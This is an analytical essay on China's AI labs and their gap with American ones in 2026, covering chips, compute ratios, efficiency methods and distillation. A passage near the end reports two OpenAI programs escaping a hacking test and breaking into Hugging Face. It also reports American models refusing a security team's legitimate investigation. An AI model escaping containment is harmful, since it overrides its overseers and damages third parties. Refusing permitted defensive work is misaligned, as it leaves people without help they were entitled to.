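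Inference has gone much better. At the end of September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of much of its software. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature", though Epoch still considers Huawei's own software years behind CUDA. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). That is decent evidence that Liang was right about inference, only half a year into his forecast.

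DeepSeek's next big model, V5, will test whether Huawei's chips are good enough for training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to use the 950 as the model's main training chip. Liang's planned purchases in May 2026 suggested less confidence in Huawei's chips. Nearly all the machines he was about to buy were Nvidia's, and he said DeepSeek bought Huawei's mainly to help build up the software around them.

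### After the leak

The host of the meeting had asked the investors not to share figures, especially chip numbers, but some awkward remarks got out. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights a remark that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could acquire some "noncompliant chips".

DeepSeek was by then negotiating a second funding round of at least 10 billion yuan. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported on 25 July that the company had suspended the deal, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. The article, published by Bloomberg, relied on anonymous sources, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Still, a founder is less likely to halt a funding round over a forgery than over a real leak.

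The pause had ended by 22 October, when Bloomberg was reporting a round of 100 billion yuan, about twice the size of the first, with the battery maker CATL and Tencent among the largest investors. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). It is doubtful that DeepSeek can turn that much money into compute. Liang had told the investors in May that he would gladly spend everything on chips within six months, but that too few were for sale at a sensible price. He said he would consider it a superb result if his purchasing department spent even 20 billion yuan in 2026.

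## Leaders at Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot on the chance of catching up

On 10 January 2026, people from several rival labs publicly discussed the prospect of overtaking the Americans across the board, four months before Liang told investors this was unrealistic. They spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University just after its stock market listing, and which DeepSeek did not attend.

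At the end of a panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese, and what would have to change first. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said 20%. Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chance was quite high. Tang Jie of Zhipu gave no number, but had warned earlier in the day that the gap might be growing.

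### Lin Junyang's 20%

Lin called it a dangerous question and named a figure only when Li pressed him. In two English translations of the panel, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he says 20% and adds that this is already optimistic. Much of the press reported his answer as "less than 20%", probably by combining the two remarks.

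In 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, estimated that China was about two years behind. By January 2026 most measurements put the lag at well under a year. Lin could still be so pessimistic because he was estimating the chance of taking the lead, which can stay low while the lag shrinks. The main reason for his pessimism was compute. He also thought rich Americans were more willing to take risks than rich Chinese, who he said preferred safe investments. His example was that Americans had put money into early electric cars that leaked and even killed people.

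Lin had little to gain from giving a low estimate of the chance of catching up. He was speaking in front of competitors, at an event where, he said, speakers weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He had slightly more self-interest in complaining about compute, since every lab wants more of it. Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and more chips for young Chinese researchers.

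### Yao Shunyu's conditions

Yao was optimistic because, he said, once someone shows that a thing can be done, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often do it better, as they did with electric cars. But his optimism depended on several conditions.

China would have to solve its compute problem, which Yao saw mainly as a problem of lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuits onto silicon. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. China would also need better software for its own chips, and its labs would need business customers who pay well, at home or abroad. More researchers would have to work on problems that nobody knows how to solve. Yao thought Chinese researchers preferred safer work. They will take on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because others have shown that it works, but few will work on long-term memory or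 continual learning.

Yao considered this last condition the most important, but it is hard to reconcile with his optimism. When Li asked him earlier in the panel which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method if one came in 2027, Yao chose OpenAI. A lab can't lead unless it is at least occasionally the first to do something. Yao did attribute part of the difference to timing, because OpenAI had started in 2022 and the Chinese labs in 2023.

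Yao's point about business customers also counts against Kai-Fu Lee's argument that a cheap, nearly equal model is good enough. Yao imagined an employee with ten tasks a day. The best model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one gets five or six. The weaker model makes two to five times as many mistakes, and because the employee doesn't know which tasks went wrong, all ten need checking. Yao said this is why many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. He agreed with Lee about ordinary consumers, since most of them use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't tell the difference.

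### Ten times the compute, or a hundred

Lin said American compute might be ten to a hundred times "ours". He did not say whether "ours" meant China's or Alibaba's.

A ratio of 100 to 1 in computing capacity is far too high for the two countries as a whole. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts US capacity at about seven times China's. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a late-2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares the top five labs on each side and puts the ratio at about 10 to 1. The institute wants to increase the US lead, as the title shows, and a large ratio helps the case for keeping the chip controls. Still, its figure is at the bottom of Lin's range and not far from Wang's.

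Any such ratio is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute. If the ratio is seven to one at the middle estimate, it would be nearly nine to one at the low end and under five to one at the high end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly a million H100s, well inside Epoch's range.

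Lin's higher numbers make more sense for Alibaba alone. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is about 37 times Alibaba's yearly amount in total and about nine times as much per company on average.

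Lin was more worried about how labs use their chips. American labs put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, he said, while at Qwen just delivering what customers had ordered used up the vast majority. This makes the gap in research much wider than the gap in chips:

research ratio = total ratio × (US share for research ÷ Chinese share for research).

If an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a tenth of its own, the American lab has 50 times as much compute for research. These shares are illustrative, since Lin gave no exact ones, but they show how a tenfold gap in chips can feel closer to a hundredfold gap to the person running the experiments.

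Open weights relieve some of this pressure, because anyone can run an open model on their own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Alibaba doesn't have to find chips for customers who run Qwen in someone else's data centre, but it may not earn anything from them.

### Whether scarcity helps

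Lin also saw an advantage in being poor, because it forces labs to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. Rich labs have little reason to do this, he said, and waste chips on models that turn out to be useless.

Qwen's small models show both a benefit and a drawback of limited compute. The team didn't have enough to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion, which takes about a quarter as much compute to train on the same text. A junior colleague persuaded Lin to release the small model so that students without many chips could finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a size in between, and small models became one of Qwen's strengths. The drawback is that some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse, and a lab without enough compute for the large test won't find out.

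Lin hoped that scarcity might push China into designing models and chips together. Alibaba had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. Lin wouldn't commit himself and said he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Transformers were still standard three years later, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

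All this is a good argument that Chinese labs will be efficient, but a weaker one that one of them will lead. Lin seems to have agreed, since he made the argument alongside his 20% estimate. When asked whether the widening compute gap frightened him, he said he was content not to be the best in the world as long as Qwen's models solved real problems.

### Tang Jie on closed models

Tang made his warning in a talk that preceded the panel. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that some people had looked at China's new open models and concluded that China had overtaken the US, but that the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. He added that the Chinese labs were making themselves feel good by competing in open source. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed", which is a weaker claim.

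Tang may have meant that Chinese models look good because people compare them with American open models, which are not America's best. This is easy to check because the public can also use the best closed models. The measured lags behind those models did not appear to widen in the first half of 2026.

He may also have meant that American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Tests of public models can't rule that out, because release dates don't show how long each side holds its models back. If the lag by release date fell from seven months to five while American labs went from holding models for two months to holding them for six, and Chinese holding times stayed the same, the true lag would grow by two months. Settling the question would require knowing when each lab finished training its models, or having outside evaluators test the unreleased ones. Liang said in May that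 one unreleased American model was a long way ahead, which fits Tang's suspicion, but Liang was also judging from outside.

A third possibility is that the benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models, and Tang gave an example from his own company. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and by his account it was ahead of the other Chinese models that day. Users then asked it to write a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting many real programming environments and training the model in them, rewarding it when its code worked. Chinese models' larger lags on private tests suggest that this kind of weakness is common. If the difference between public and private results kept growing, that would be decent evidence for Tang's view.

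On the panel he said the gap was in research, especially in company labs. He proposed judging models by "intelligence efficiency" as well as by capability. This is the gain in intelligence for each unit of investment. A lab might increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100, spend one or two billion, and gain very little. The measure is sensible, but it also favours labs with few chips. A much less efficient company can still have the better model if it has ten times the compute.

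However, Tang was confident that 2026 would bring a major change of method, perhaps in continual learning or memory, and hoped it would come from Zhipu. He also suggested the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for research and less delivery work.

### Moonshot's route

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot spoke at the meeting but was not on the panel. His talk, on getting more out of the same resources, shows what efficiency means in practice more clearly than Lin's or Tang's remarks do.

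Moonshot's first method was to use an optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. According to ChinaTalk, Muon doubled Moonshot's "token efficiency", so the model learned as much from a given amount of text as it otherwise would have from twice as much. That halves the compute needed to reach a given result. It helps even a lab with plenty of chips, because good text is scarce. Training with Muon was unstable at first, and some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism grew out of control. Moonshot added a correction called QK-Clip to keep them within bounds, then trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 without trouble.

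The second method, Kimi Linear, changes how attention works. In ordinary attention, the model compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each new piece, so ten times the text needs ten times the work. The summary usually loses details, but Moonshot reported that its version beat ordinary attention on long tasks while running six to ten times faster. This matters most for agents, models that work through a job in many steps and have to keep track of all of them. Yang said K2 could make two or three hundred tool calls in a row.

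The two gains can't simply be multiplied, because the first, from Muon, reduces the compute needed for training, while the second mainly speeds up work on long texts. If methods in general improve threefold a year, as assumed for Liang's fourfold shortfall, then Muon's doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years of progress, or about seven and a half months. By the same formula, a tenfold shortage of compute puts a lab about two years behind. Muon would therefore offset less than a third of that delay, and only while American labs don't use the same method. They can, since Moonshot published its results and Muon itself came from Keller Jordan, a researcher in the US.

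### The distillation dispute

By that calculation, a lab with a tenth of the compute should be about two years behind if both sides use equally good methods, but the measured lags are months. American companies and officials attribute the smaller gap to the Chinese labs training on the outputs of American models.

In July 2026, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The House committee later reached much the same conclusion. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, also in July, intensified the argument. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

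Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, so it has an interest in the answer. DeepSeek has partly denied the charge. In the reviewer exchange published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, it said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text, which is true of almost every recent model.

The timing of K3 suggests that distillation can't fully explain it. Cain (2026) recounts in *China has subverted the AI race* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, that a US export-control order suspended access until 1 July, and that K3 came out fifteen days later. Moonshot can hardly have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's outputs in that time, although it could have used older American models. Distillation also doesn't explain faster attention or a better optimiser. Along with smuggled chips, real engineering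 and the general ease of following, it probably helps explain why the gap is smaller than compute would predict.

A better test of whether Chinese labs depend on American chips and models has just begun. In November, Washington and the American labs moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and model outputs used for distillation (Michael Parekh, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). If the lag grows in 2027, the Chinese labs depended on at least one of these sources. It will be hard to tell which, because all three restrictions came together.

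### From January to December 2026

The three labs did well after the meeting. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the American leaders by only months. Cain reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index at its launch, behind two American systems. These results don't contradict Lin's forecast, which covers three to five years and so runs until at least 2029. Third place also fits Yao's description of fast followers.

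One use of GLM-5.2 also supports Lin's view that usefulness matters more than rank. In July, two OpenAI programs escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to investigate with the best American models, but the models refused because the requests looked like hacking. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The launch complicates Tang's contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones. If other Chinese labs also keep their weights closed, comparisons between open and closed models will no longer show how far China is behind. Alibaba will also have to serve every Qwen4-Max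 user from chips it owns or rents, the burden Lin complained about.

As for Tang's change of method, Liang still regarded continual learning as unsolved in May.

Lin has left Alibaba. He announced on 4 March that he was stepping down, according to ifeng's *今年最火90后* (2026), and founded Pragmatik Labs, which plans to build agents for office work and for robots. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in November, although it had not released a product. Lin had said in January that wealthy people in China prefer safe things, but at least some of them were willing to take a risk on him.
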